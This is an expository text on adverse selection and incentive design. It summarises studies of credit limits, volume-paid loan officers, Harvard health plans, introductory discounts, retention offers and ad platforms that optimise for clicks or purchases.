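Cui and Smith (2026), in *Adverse Selection and Learning in Consumer Credit Markets*, tested the effect using the credit records of 24 million people. They compared banks that followed the rule, and so raised limits only for customers who accepted the increase, with a large bank that regulators later found had broken it. At the bank that broke the rule, customers whose limits rose had about 3.5% less overdue debt over the next two years than similar customers whose limits had not changed. At the other banks, customers whose limits rose had about 1% more overdue debt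 than similar customers. The 4.6% gap amounts to only $6.63 per account per year, and the gap in debts that banks wrote off was $3.28.

These figures depend on a comparison with a single bank, so other differences between the banks could explain some of the gap, although Cui and Smith controlled for credit scores, existing limits and fixed differences between borrowers. They also assume that the bank was breaking the rule from the beginning, but regulators examined its conduct only from February 2015 to March 2017.

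The banks that asked for consent made their increases about 19% smaller, as one would expect of a lender facing adverse selection, but offered them slightly more often. Cui and Smith suggest that an offer became a cheap test, because a customer who accepts a small increase gives the bank information it can use to decide on the next one. In their model, a lender with only one chance to raise the limit makes smaller offers but not more frequent ones.

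### Loan officers paid for volume

In the studies so far, customers did most of the selecting, but at an American bank that began paying some loan officers for volume in 2005, the officers did it themselves. Agarwal and Ben-David studied more than 30,000 small-business loan applications handled by over 130 officers in 2004 and 2005. About half of the officers moved from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a volume bonus. The bank chose them by which of two old personnel computer systems held their records, and the two groups' applications and loans had looked similar in 2004.

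The bank wanted its officers to seek out new customers. In 2005, officers on variable pay approved 59% of applications, while those on a fixed salary approved 51%. The officers on variable pay did not bring in noticeably more or better applications.

| Outcome | Change under the bonus |
|---|---|
| Applications received | No significant change |
| Loans made per officer | +31% |
| Average loan size | +15% |
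| Time to a decision | About 3 days less, from about 40 |
| Credit scores and interest rates of approved loans | No significant change |
| Default within a year | +1.2 percentage points, from 4.3% |

The default rate rose by 28% in relative terms, although the paper's headline figure is 24%. The additional loans were worse than this average suggests. If the loans that officers would have made anyway had kept defaulting at 4.3%, the extra 31 loans for every 100 must have defaulted at about 9%. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the original borrowers also received larger loans, which were harder to repay. Under the bonus, 17% of approved loans exceeded the amount requested, up from about 3% under fixed salaries, and these loans defaulted more often.

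The officers' own judgment had kept many of the bad loans out. Before deciding, an officer interviewed the applicant, looked into the business and gave it a risk rating. Officers on the bonus gave outside credit scores nearly twice as much weight as salaried officers did, and their own ratings had no detectable effect on the decision. An applicant with a good score and a worrying business plan now got the loan. Because approved borrowers looked just as good on paper, the bank charged them no more than before.

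A statistical model built on the previous year's loans could still predict defaults among new loans of a normal size, but it failed for unusually large ones because the earlier data included few like them. But the bank's risk managers tracked defaults every month, and by early 2006 they had seen enough to recommend ending the scheme. The bank returned everyone to a fixed salary.

Agarwal and Ben-David cite a similar result from India, where Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran an experiment with a commercial bank's loan officers. Rewarding the officers for volume led to more approvals and worse loans.

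### The end of a generous health plan at Harvard

The closest real case to the unraveling insurance pool in the previous section happened at Harvard University. Until 1995, Harvard paid more towards its employees' health insurance if they chose an expensive plan. It then began paying the same amount towards every plan, so employees who chose a more expensive one had to pay the whole difference. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, followed what happened to the most generous plan, which offered a wide choice of doctors. The figures below are for individual cover among the employees who moved to the new system first.

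| Year | Extra cost to the employee, compared with an average cheaper plan | Share choosing the generous plan | Full premium (1995 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $361 | 18% | $2,828 |
| 1995 | $731 | 14% | $2,773 |
| 1996 | $1,414 | 9% | $3,228 |
| 1997 | Plan withdrawn | | |

Harvard's new policy caused the first jump in the extra cost, and selection caused much of the second. The people who left at the end of 1995 had cost the plan an average of $1,893 that year, while those who stayed had cost $2,648. The plan lost money, so the insurer raised the premium by 16%, and more people left. The plan lost money again in 1996, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it.

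Cutler and Reber used two unions with about 3,000 members as a comparison group because they did not accept the new policy until 1996. The generous plan kept almost all its share of these employees in 1995, then lost more than half of it in 1996, when the higher price began to apply to them. This makes it hard to attribute the plan's decline to a general change in taste.

The first people to leave the generous plan were 46 years old on average. Those who stayed averaged 50, and those already in the cheaper plans averaged 41. Their moves therefore tended to raise the average age in both the generous plan and the cheaper plans they joined, which is another composition effect.

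Age was known at Harvard, so the insurers could have predicted that a 60-year-old would cost more than a 30-year-old, but they had to accept everyone at the same price. A seller that has information but cannot use it, or chooses not to, faces the same selection as a seller that lacks it.

Harvard itself benefited, because tougher bargaining and competition between insurers cut its premiums by 5–8%. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss from adverse selection at 2–4% of the university's previous health insurance spending, so Harvard could in principle have compensated everyone who missed the old plan. But its savings came mostly from insurers' profits, so society as a whole had a net loss from adverse selection.

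### Long-term care insurance, where two kinds of buyer cancel out

Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found that some people buy long-term care insurance because they know they are likely to need care, and these buyers are riskier than insurers expect. Others buy it because they have a strong taste for insurance. These are the cautious buyers who make this market an example of advantageous selection, and they are safer than insurers expect. Overall, people with more insurance are no more likely to enter a nursing home than people with less.

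NBER's *Long-Term Care Insurance and Nursing Home Use* found the hidden risk by comparing people's own estimates of their chance of entering a nursing home with the forecasts of an insurance industry model. The model used each person's age, sex, physical limitations and mental functioning. People who rated their risk above the model's forecast were more likely both to buy long-term care insurance and to enter a nursing home.

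The researchers identified cautious buyers by whether they took preventive steps such as flu shots and cancer screening, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. The two kinds of buyer offset each other, so an insurer that saw no difference in claims between people with more and less cover could easily conclude that its customers knew nothing it didn't. A marketing agent could upset this balance without changing the price, for instance by learning that worried people with failing health respond best to its advertisements.

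### When selection is large, small or reversed

Whether a product attracts riskier customers depends largely on why people want it. Borrowers who accept a bad credit card offer often do so because other lenders have refused them, which also makes them more likely to default. People may buy insurance because they are cautious, which would make them less likely to file a claim. An estimate from one product therefore can't be safely applied to another, even within the same company.

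Selection also does more damage when customers can move easily. At Harvard, where employees could change plans every year, a 1% rise in a plan's premium cut its enrollment by about 2%. Nelson estimates that credit card customers find it hard to open a new account, especially if their scores are low, so the safer ones leave more slowly.

Profit margins also mattered. Before the CARD Act, lenders charged the typical subprime customer over 40% more than cost, and Nelson finds that the gains to consumers would have shrunk or disappeared if markups had been much lower. Harvard's generous plan, by contrast, was already losing money in 1995.

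Even an insurance pool that starts out balanced can deteriorate as lower-risk people leave. In *Dynamic Inefficiencies in Insurance Markets*, Finkelstein, McGarry and Sufi found that people who dropped their long-term care policies turned out to be lower-risk than people who had looked the same at purchase but kept theirs. An insurer that checked for selection only among new buyers would miss this change.

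## What discounts, free trials and retention offers do to a customer base

A lender with a worse pool of customers eventually sees more defaults, and an insurer sees more claims. At a newspaper or television company, the usual sign is more cancellations. Someone who takes a cheap first month and then cancels may cost little to serve, but the firm can easily spend more on winning that person than it gets back. An agent rewarded for sign-ups will already have earned its reward when the customer cancels.

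### Why a cheap start attracts less committed people

An introductory offer lowers the value that people must expect before they try something. Suppose a service costs $20 a month. Each month is worth $30 to people it suits and $5 to people it doesn't, and they can find out only by trying it for a month. Those it suits then stay for five more months, and the rest cancel. Someone who thinks the service has a chance q of suiting them can expect to gain

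at full price: 60q − 15(1 − q)

with the first month at $10: 70q − 5(1 − q)

At full price, trying the service is worthwhile only if q is at least 20%. At half price, about 7% is enough, and if the first month is free, anyone can gain by trying. In a hypothetical population of 1,500 people, q is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each person judges their own q correctly.

| Price of first month | Sign-ups | People who stay | Revenue over six months |
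|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1,200 | 720 | $96,000 |
| $10 | 1,400 | 747 | $88,700 |
| Free | 1,500 | 750 | $75,000 |

The half-price month adds 200 sign-ups but only 27 lasting customers. The share who stay falls from 60% to 53%, entirely because the newcomers are less likely to stay. Revenue falls mainly because the 1,200 people who would have paid full price save a total of $12,000, while the newcomers bring in only about $4,700.

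The same offer would raise revenue if many people were slightly too doubtful to try the service at full price. With another 1,000 people who each had a 15% chance of liking it, the half-price month would attract them all, 150 would stay, and revenue would be about $17,700 higher than at full price. Whether a discount makes sense therefore depends a good deal on how many people are unsure about the product.

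### What a customer is worth over time

To compare offers, a firm needs to estimate what customers will bring in after they join. *Customer lifetime value* is the discounted profit that it expects from a customer over the whole relationship. Direct marketers have long relied on this measure, as Berger and Nasr note in *Customer Lifetime Value*. One common way to write it is

CLV = Σ m_t S_t / (1 + d)^t − A

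where the sum runs over the periods t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, m_t is the profit from an active customer in period t, and S_t is the chance that the person is still a customer. The discount rate d reflects the fact that money next year is worth less than money today, and A is the cost of winning the customer. If profit stays at m and the chance of staying from one period to the next is always s, the formula becomes m(1 + d)/(1 + d − s) − A. A customer who brings in $100 a year and cost $60 to win is worth $307 if s is 80% and d is 10%, but only $123 if s is 50%.

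Assuming that s stays constant is risky because the least committed customers leave first. Suppose half of a firm's new customers pay $100 once and leave, while the others have a 90% chance of staying each year. Only 45% of the group will remain in the second year. If the firm assumed that 45% would also stay in every later year, it would value the average new customer at $169 before acquisition costs. The correct figure is $325, because the customers who remain each have a 90% chance of staying another year.

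### Discounts at a newspaper and an online grocer

Lewis (2006), in *Customer Acquisition Promotions and Customer Asset Value*, studied 1,578 subscribers to a big-city newspaper that charged an average of $2.40 a week. Of these, 374 had started at full price and 1,204 with a discount of up to $1.25 a week that ended at renewal. Lewis estimated that about 70% of full-price subscribers renewed, compared with about 35% of those who had started with $1 off. After 40 months, more than a quarter of the full-price group still subscribed, compared with less than a tenth of the $1-off group.

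By this estimate, a full-price subscriber would bring in about $280 in revenue over time, and one who started with 35% off would bring in about $150. When the model assumed a constant rate of leaving, the estimate for the discounted subscriber was only $60, for the reason just described.

Among people who renewed, the gap was much smaller. A full-price subscriber was worth about $560, and one who had started with 35% off was worth about 10% less. This fits the idea that the discount mostly brought in people who tried the newspaper and decided not to pay full price.

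The gap lasted longer at an online grocer. Lewis followed 2,862 people who first ordered in the same quarter, about 25% of them with a discount of $5 to $25. New customers without a discount were worth about $360 in revenue, and those who got $12 off were worth about half that. Even among people who ordered again, the figures were about $875 without a discount and $475 with $10 off. The grocer changed its prices from week to week, so a bargain hunter could keep returning for the deals, whereas anyone who renewed the newspaper had to pay full price.

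The newspaper's full-price subscribers had contacted it themselves, while it had approached the others, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Lewis therefore repeated the renewal analysis using only people who had received a discount, and those with deeper discounts were still less likely to renew. The evidence from the grocer is stronger because the grocer gave discounts at random to people who clicked on a banner advertisement. But Lewis could observe only the people who then placed an order. A deeper discount may have attracted different people or led the same people to expect low prices, and these data can't fully separate the two explanations.

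### Free trials of digital television

The same problem arises with free trials. Datta, Foubert and van Heerde (2015) studied 16,512 customers who joined a European digital television service while it was offering both a regular contract with a one-year commitment and a three-month free trial. Trial customers could return the equipment within three months without penalty. By the end of the study, 48% of the 12,612 trial customers had left, compared with 34% of the 3,900 regular ones.

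The researchers matched each trial customer with a regular customer who had a similar estimated chance of taking the trial, based on age, household size, income, when they joined, and the marketing and prices they had encountered. As a check, they also modeled people's choice of offer together with their later behavior, and got similar results. They estimated that the average trial customer was worth €101 over three years, 59% less than the €245 for the average regular customer.

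It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from selection. Datta and colleagues wanted to know how a free start affects a customer's relationship with a company, so they tried to remove differences in who took the trial. If they succeeded, the gap is closer to moral hazard. But matching can't account for how much each person wanted the service beforehand, and the alternative model handles such hidden differences only by making assumptions about them, so some of the gap may still be adverse selection. A company deciding whether to offer a trial needs to count both effects, since both cost it money.

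The 59% gap also depends on how the company treats people afterwards. Once the free months were over, trial and regular customers stayed at similar rates, partly because the company contacted trial customers about twice as often. The researchers calculated customers' value by simulating the same marketing for both groups. A 1% increase in direct marketing raised trial customers' value by about 0.41%, compared with 0.08% for regular customers. A company that stopped marketing to trial customers because they were worth less on average could therefore widen the gap.

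Datta and colleagues calculate that the trial must attract 2.42 times as many customers as the regular contract to produce the same total value. But this figure covers only customers who stayed beyond the third month, which about 68% of trial customers and 81% of regular ones did. If those who left earlier were worth nothing, the trial would need almost three times as many sign-ups as the regular contract.

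### A savings bonus at a European bank

A major European bank attracted several thousand new savers through six campaigns that offered a high interest rate for a few months. Higher bonus rates drew more people. Many left as soon as the rate fell to its normal level, and a larger share left when the bonus had been higher. After that, people left at a nearly constant rate.

Savers who came for a higher bonus deposited at least as much as others. A bonus paid as interest is worth more to people with larger balances, so even those who planned to leave had a reason to keep plenty of money in the account. But savers who came for a higher bonus were less likely to take up the bank's other products. When the bonus was very high, the estimated loss of value per customer outweighed the gain in numbers, so the total value of the new customers fell. An agent rewarded for opening accounts would have kept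 raising the bonus past that point.

### When deeper discounts bring better customers

Discounts do not always reduce later spending. *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) reports three experiments with a mail-order company that sold durable goods. In each, the company sent randomly chosen households one of two versions of a catalog. The versions differed only in the sale prices of some items, with discounts averaging about 30% in one and 60% in the other. People who ordered from either version then received the same later catalogs, and the researchers tracked their purchases for about two years.

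| Customers | Later items per buyer: smaller discount | Later items per buyer: deeper discount | Average later price: smaller discount | Average later price: deeper discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 7.67 | 6.89 | $95.51 | $84.86 |
| New, first experiment | 1.59 | 1.82 | $95.94 | $92.30 |
| New, second experiment | 0.99 | 1.33 | $106.36 | $95.49 |

Deeper discounts nearly doubled the share of new households that ordered, and those households also bought more items later. This increase was only marginally significant in the first experiment with new customers but clearer in the second. These buyers chose cheaper items, but multiplying items by price still gives about 10% more later revenue per new buyer in the first experiment and about 20% more in the second.

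Established customers who responded to the deeper discount bought fewer items later than those who responded to the smaller one, mostly because the deeper discount prompted more occasional buyers to order. They had placed an average of 4.66 orders before the experiment, compared with 5.58 in the smaller-discount group. When Anderson and Simester accounted for customers' earlier orders, the drop in later items shrank from 10.8% to 1.4%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. All of these people had bought from the company before, so it hadn't acquired worse customers.

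The fall in prices paid is harder to explain this way. Even after accounting for their earlier purchases, established customers who responded to the deeper discount later chose items that cost about $11 less. The effect was strongest among people who used to buy expensive items, so some good customers seem to have learned from the discount to look for bargains.

Anderson and Simester think that learning also explains the better results among new customers. Someone who knows little about a company may take a low first price as a sign that its products are good value. If so, the effect should be stronger in people with less experience of the company. Among established customers who had bought only once or twice, and not recently, the deeper discount did raise later purchases by about 26%. The experiments don't show what people learned. They may have formed a better opinion of the products,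 come to expect low prices, or just got into the habit of buying when they saw a sale.

Learning can outweigh selection even when a discount attracts less interested people. Suppose 100 people respond to a small discount and later buy one item each. A deeper discount attracts 80 more, who would normally buy only 0.6 items each, so the average would fall to 0.82. If the deeper discount also improves everyone's impression of the company and raises later purchases by half, the average becomes 1.23. A company that saw only the final average might conclude that the discount had attracted more interested customers.

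Lewis suggests that the results differ from those at the newspaper and the grocer partly because of what the companies sell. The catalog's customers typically waited almost a year between orders, while people buy newspapers and groceries often. The catalog company also lowered prices on many items for everyone who received that version of the catalog, instead of giving individuals a discount on a first purchase. A catalog with low prices may leave people with a vague impression that the company is inexpensive, which brings them back.

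### Customers who come through friends

A firm can also change its pool by changing how people hear about it. Datta and colleagues cite Schmitt, Skiera and Van den Bulte (2011), who found that customers from a referral program were more likely to stay than other customers. A customer who is more likely to stay has a higher lifetime value if profits and acquisition costs are similar. Datta and colleagues also cite Villanueva, Yoo and Hanssens (2008), who found that customers who came through word of mouth stayed longer and referred more customers.

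A likely reason is that people know which of their friends would enjoy a product. Neither study corrected for selection, but that matters less here because a firm choosing where to find customers wants to benefit from selection. A generous payment for each referral could weaken the advantage, because existing customers would then be rewarded for the number of people they bring in and have less reason to consider whether the product suits those people.

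### Offers to people who might leave

Companies also use discounts and gifts to keep the customers they have. Many try to predict who is most likely to leave and make those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argues that this is often the wrong target. What counts is how much the offer changes a person's behavior:

effect of offer = chance of staying with it − chance of staying without it

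Suppose an offer would reduce each customer's chance of leaving from 90% to 89% in one group of 100, and from 30% to 20% in another group of 100. On average, the offer would keep one extra customer in the first group and ten in the second.

To find the people an offer would influence, a company first tests it on a random sample of customers, leaving some without the offer for comparison. It then uses customers' characteristics and past behavior to predict how much the offer would affect everyone else. Ascarza tried this with data from two field experiments, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In one, a North American membership organization added a gift to its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered customers extra credit for topping up. Choosing people by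 their predicted response to the offer reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by their risk of leaving. In some cases, giving the offer to those most likely to leave drove more of them away.

Well-meant advice can also drive customers away. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) ran an experiment in which a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of them left, compared with 6% of customers who received no recommendation. The advice may have prompted customers who hadn't noticed they were paying too much to compare the company with its rivals. Ascarza says in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* that many companies' efforts to keep customers are having "the opposite effect".

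Contacting customers who are likely to leave can still help keep them. In a randomized trial at a large telecommunications company, *Target the Ego or Target the Group* found that putting such customers on a list for a phone call reduced their chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The result doesn't show whether calling a different group would have kept more customers.

Keeping more customers can reduce profit. If an offer costs $30 per customer and mainly persuades people worth $20 to stay, the company loses money. Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, therefore ranked customers by how much profit an offer would add after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this ranking were significantly more profitable than those based on competing methods. An agent rewarded for each person who stays after receiving an offer would do best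 by contacting people who never meant to leave, which is a form of creaming.

### A half-price beer in Japan

Tsujikawa, Nakano and Hoshino (2025), in *Coupon Redemption, Churn, and Customer Lifetime Value for a Newly-Launched Noncontractual Product*, tested a coupon on nearly 130,000 customers of a Japanese supermarket chain. The chain offered a random group a half-price coupon for a newly launched product in its beer category, and 3.83% of that group used it.

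People who use a beer coupon probably like beer and bargains more than other people do, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers used the random assignment to avoid this problem. In simplified form, their method is

effect on people who used the coupon = difference between the two whole groups ÷ share who used it

Customers in the coupon group were 0.4 percentage points less likely to stop buying the product than those in the other group. Dividing this difference by 0.0383 gives about 10 points, close to the full model's estimate of about 12. The calculation assumes the coupon had no effect on people who didn't use it.

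Using the coupon also raised a customer's expected value to the product by more than 30%. The gains were largest among people who had previously spent little on the manufacturer's beer. The chance of giving up the product fell by about 15 percentage points for customers who had spent well below the average, but by only about 4 points for those well above it. These people were all existing customers of the supermarket, so the results don't show how the coupon would change the mix of people entering a shop.

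The results need some caution. Supermarket customers don't give notice when they leave, so the researchers had to estimate from purchase histories who was still an active buyer. Those histories included the half-price purchase itself, which may have been enough to make some coupon users look like continuing customers.

The manufacturer benefited more than the supermarket. People who used the coupon also became more valuable buyers of the manufacturer's other beers, but their expected total spending on beer at the supermarket didn't clearly increase. Many probably switched from other brands the supermarket already sold. An agent working for the manufacturer would have good reason to repeat the offer, while one working for the supermarket might ask for a higher fee to distribute the coupons.

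### When an offer makes the pool worse

A discount that attracts customers worth half as much has to attract at least twice as many to bring in as much money, and even then the firm may gain little. By Lewis's estimates for the newspaper, 100 full-price subscribers would bring in $28,000 over time, while 200 subscribers attracted by a 35% discount would bring in $30,000, an average of $150 each. The extra hundred subscribers would add only $20 each, and printing and delivering their newspapers could easily cost more than that. Lewis did not have data on how many people each discount attracted, so it isn't clear whether the newspaper's discounts increased its profits.

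An offer is most likely to worsen the customer base when people can take the benefit and leave before giving much in return, as the bank's savers could. The risk is also greater when people already know the product, because a trial teaches them little and the discount goes mostly to people who would have paid full price or have already decided not to. Frequent later deals, like the grocer's, let bargain hunters stay without becoming more profitable. A deep discount makes much more sense for an unfamiliar product that many people would like once they tried it.

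Waiting to see who stays before rewarding the agent would help, but it would not be enough. In the $20 service example, making the first month free instead of half price raises the number of people who stay from 747 to 750. An agent rewarded for customers who stay would still choose the free month, even though it reduces revenue by almost $14,000. To prevent this, the reward would also have to subtract the cost of the discount, including the part that goes to people who would have joined without it.

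## Advertising systems that choose whom to reach

A discount changes who accepts an offer, but online, software usually decides who hears about it in the first place. An advertiser that asks the advertising platform for clicks instead of purchases can end up with different customers, even if the product, price and advertisement stay the same.

### How a platform finds an audience

On Meta's Facebook and Instagram, an advertiser describes a broad target audience, sets a budget and names the event it wants, such as a click or a purchase. According to Facebook's *Bidding Overview*, a guide for software developers, the platform uses this goal to decide "which people get your ad". A model predicts how likely each person is to produce the event.

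*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform then delivers the ads. Each time a user could see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids, the predicted chance of the event and the ad's quality for users. The platform then observes who responds, updates its predictions and uses them to spend the rest of the budget. Purchases usually happen on the advertiser's own website, so the advertiser installs a *pixel*, a small piece of code that reports purchases to the platform.

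Here the delivery system is the agent, the advertiser is the principal and the chosen event is the reward. Leaving aside the quality of the ad,

effective bid for a view = what the advertiser offers per event × chance that this person produces the event

Suppose a shop can offer either $1 per click or $20 per purchase, and a rival bids $30 per 1,000 views, whoever the viewers are. The figures below are also per 1,000 views.

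| Viewers | Clicks | Purchases | Shop's bid if it pays for clicks | Shop's bid if it pays for purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 50 | 0.5 | $50 | $10 |
| Bargain hunters | 10 | 2 | $10 | $40 |
| Loyal customers | 8 | 1 | $8 | $20 |

The shop outbids its rival only for the browsers if it pays for clicks, and only for the bargain hunters if it pays for purchases. In both cases the loyal customers never see the ad, although the shop did nothing to exclude them.

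Some systems combine the two targets. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a method in which the advertiser bids for clicks and the system adjusts each bid to the person's predicted chance of buying after a click. If 5% of the shop's clicks normally lead to a purchase but only 1% of browsers' clicks do, the system cuts the $1 bid to 20 cents for browsers. This is equivalent to offering $20 per purchase. Other advertisers let software set the bid from the platform's predictions and a target cost per customer, as *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) explains.

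Neundorf and Öztürk (2023), in *How to improve representativeness and cost-effectiveness in samples recruited through meta*, showed how much the chosen event matters when they used Meta's ads to recruit people for a survey. They ran the same ad with the same budget under different goals. In Turkey, the campaigns that sought clicks got 17,906 clicks but only 203 completed surveys, while those that sought completed surveys got 4,603 clicks and 1,678 completions. The gap in completions was much smaller in the UK, where the click campaigns produced 756 and the completion campaigns 1,032. British campaigns that aimed only to reach as many people as possible produced six completions.

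Neundorf and Öztürk found no substantial difference in sample quality, so the better target did not recruit noticeably less representative or less attentive respondents. The click campaigns' main fault was spending most of the money on people who clicked and then left.

### Clicks or purchases in 70,000 campaigns

Few survey participants would have taken part without seeing an ad, but many of a shop's customers would have bought anyway, so a researcher needs to know how many to measure what the ad achieves. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) measured this for more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time, and one of them owned stock in it. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block publication because of the findings.

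The experiment ran for a week in autumn 2021, on live campaigns whose advertisers had asked for purchases. Advertisers could opt out, but 94% of the accounts that saw the notice did not. In each campaign, the researchers took a random 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget and let the system go on seeking purchases. They took another 5% of each and had the system seek clicks. Within both groups, they withheld the ad from a random tenth of the people, who instead saw whichever ad came second in the auction. Then

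incremental customers = buyers in the group eligible for the ad − buyers expected in that group without it

Suppose 60 of 9,000 eligible people buy, and 4 of the 1,000 people in the comparison group do. About 36 of the 9,000 would have bought anyway, so the ad added about 24 customers. If it cost $900, each incremental customer cost about $37.50.

| Cost per incremental customer | Seeking purchases | Seeking clicks | Increase |
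|---|---|---|---|
| During the experiment | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| Six months later | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |

The first column shows medians, and the second reduces them by the median loss. During the experiment, $1,000 of advertising brought in a median of 26.2 customers when the system optimized for purchases, and the median campaign brought in 6.2 fewer when it optimized for clicks. At a typical weekly budget of $1,259, optimizing for clicks would bring in about 25 new customers instead of 33.

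The cost per incremental customer varied widely across campaigns. Even when the system optimized for purchases, it was below $5.86 for a tenth of campaigns and above $241.95 for another tenth. When the system optimized for clicks instead, small advertisers lost 17.6 customers per $1,000 and large ones lost 3.8. But small advertisers' ads had worked much better to begin with, so their cost per customer rose by 28%, compared with 39% for large ones.

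About a tenth of the campaigns would have done better with clicks as the target. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that targeting purchases sometimes led the system to people who would have bought anyway. As Ascarza points out about retention offers, the people most likely to act are not always the ones whose behavior the company can change most.

### What the follow-up adds

In a follow-up, the researchers tested whether ads optimized for clicks also brought in customers who were less likely to keep buying. Six months after the experiment, they looked at who bought from the same advertisers during one week. Ads optimized for purchases had produced a median of 8.9 incremental buyers per $1,000, and the median loss from optimizing for clicks instead was 2.4 buyers per $1,000.

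Compared with the purchase target, the click target cut short-term customers by about 24% and later customers by about 27%. There were 34 later customers for every 100 short-term ones under the purchase target and 33 under the click target. These ratios are rough because they divide medians, but they suggest that seeking clicks mainly wasted money on people who didn't buy, and that the customers it did win were about as likely to last as those won under the purchase target.

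The long-term estimate is also less certain. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reported a six-month gap of only 16% and a short-term gap of 35%, the latter close to the final figure. Later ads aimed at people who had visited the advertiser's website may also have caused some of the later purchases.

### Choosing an audience and having the data

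Wernerfelt and colleagues studied what advertisers would lose if privacy rules or changes to phones stopped platforms from tracking purchases made elsewhere. A delivery system uses purchase data both as an outcome to predict and as information about people that helps it make predictions. The experiment removed only the outcome, because the researchers could not remove every trace of purchase data from the information about people.

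This is a good test of audience selection because the advertisers, their products and their ads stayed the same while the system was optimized for a different response. The click model was simpler than the one Meta normally uses, but in a separate test, using the simpler model raised the cost per purchase by only about 10%, and the main result was similar after adjusting for this.

The 31% figure probably understates what the purchase data are worth, because a system without any purchase data would also predict clicks less well. The experiment shows what happens when only one advertiser changes its target. If every advertiser lost its purchase data at once, ad prices would change too, and platforms might develop other ways to find buyers.

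### Two ads, two audiences

Advertisers often compare ads using a platform's own A/B test. The platform randomly assigns people to be eligible for either ad A or ad B. Within each group, the delivery system then shows the ad to the people it predicts will respond to it. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people despite the random assignment, a pattern called *divergent delivery*.

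While helping the City of Detroit recruit staff through Facebook in 2018, Braun and Schwartz found that ads with the same target audience reached different mixes of people (*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, 2024). All the ads targeted people aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads showing a male patrol officer. These differences are small, but gender is one of the few traits the platform reports to advertisers, and the system also selects people by many traits it doesn't report.

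Braun and Schwartz show how an advertising system's choice of whom to reach can reverse a test's result. In their example, the test compares an ad that relies on words with one that relies on numbers, and the audience contains "Poets" and "Quants". The example's figures can be read as extra sales per 1,000 viewers.

| | Gain among Poets | Gain among Quants | Quants' share of viewers | Average gain |
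|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better for both groups, but the numbers ad wins the test because more of its viewers are Quants, who respond well to either ad. If 57% of each ad's viewers were Quants, the words ad would win by 23 to 20. Withholding each ad from a random group of its own audience measures that ad's effect correctly, but it doesn't solve the problem because the two audiences still differ.

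Burtch and colleagues, four of whom worked for Meta, measured how common this is by comparing the two audiences in 181,890 A/B tests. They used demographic traits, activity on the platform and the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarize each user. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The share was 0.16% in 3,204 tests that compared people eligible for an ad with a random group who weren't.

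Some of those A/B tests deliberately used different budgets or target audiences. Among tests with matching settings, 14.4% of the differences exceeded the threshold when the system optimized for purchases or similar actions, compared with 5.1% when it optimized only for awareness of the ad. This is consistent with the audiences diverging because the system searches for people likely to respond.

Meta's researchers regard divergent delivery as intentional and useful. An advertiser that plans to run the winning ad on the same platform wants to know how each ad will do with the audience the system finds for it. By that standard, the numbers ad is the better choice. But Detroit wanted to use what it learned in posters and at job fairs, where Facebook's system would not choose the audience. For those uses, the test could have led it to pick the weaker message. Even on the platform, the words ad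 would have gained 26 if it had reached the numbers ad's viewers, but an advertiser could not learn this from the test.

Researchers also mistake Google and Facebook A/B tests for randomized experiments. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that these tools do not assign ads to people at random. Burtch and colleagues found little or no imbalance between the ads' audiences when every ad sought maximum reach, with the same budget, bids, schedule, placement and target audience, and each person saw it about once. Advertisers rarely test ads this way. Only three of the 181,890 tests passed the strictest filter, although 17 older tests and one built for the purpose gave similar results.

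*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on the effect of comments under social media posts, went further by setting a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in its chosen audience, which leaves the delivery system little choice over who sees the ad. This is expensive, and it gives up the targeting that most advertisers are paying for.

### Bidding for predicted customer value

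A purchase is a better target than a click, and the next step is to bid for what the customer will be worth. In the earlier example, suppose a bargain hunter who buys is worth $10 to the shop over time, a browser who buys $20 and a loyal customer $100. Even bidding for purchases then loses money, because 1,000 views cost at least $30 to win and bring in $20. If the shop instead bids each person's expected value, it bids $10 for browsers, $20 for bargain hunters and $100 for loyal customers. It then wins only the loyal customers and makes about $70 per 1,000 views.

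Facebook lets advertisers choose value as a goal. Google describes a system at the retailer Pandora that uses a model to estimate, at checkout, how much a new customer will spend in future. The bidding software then bids more for shoppers who look valuable and less for likely one-time buyers. Google is describing a product it sells, so its account is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it gains.

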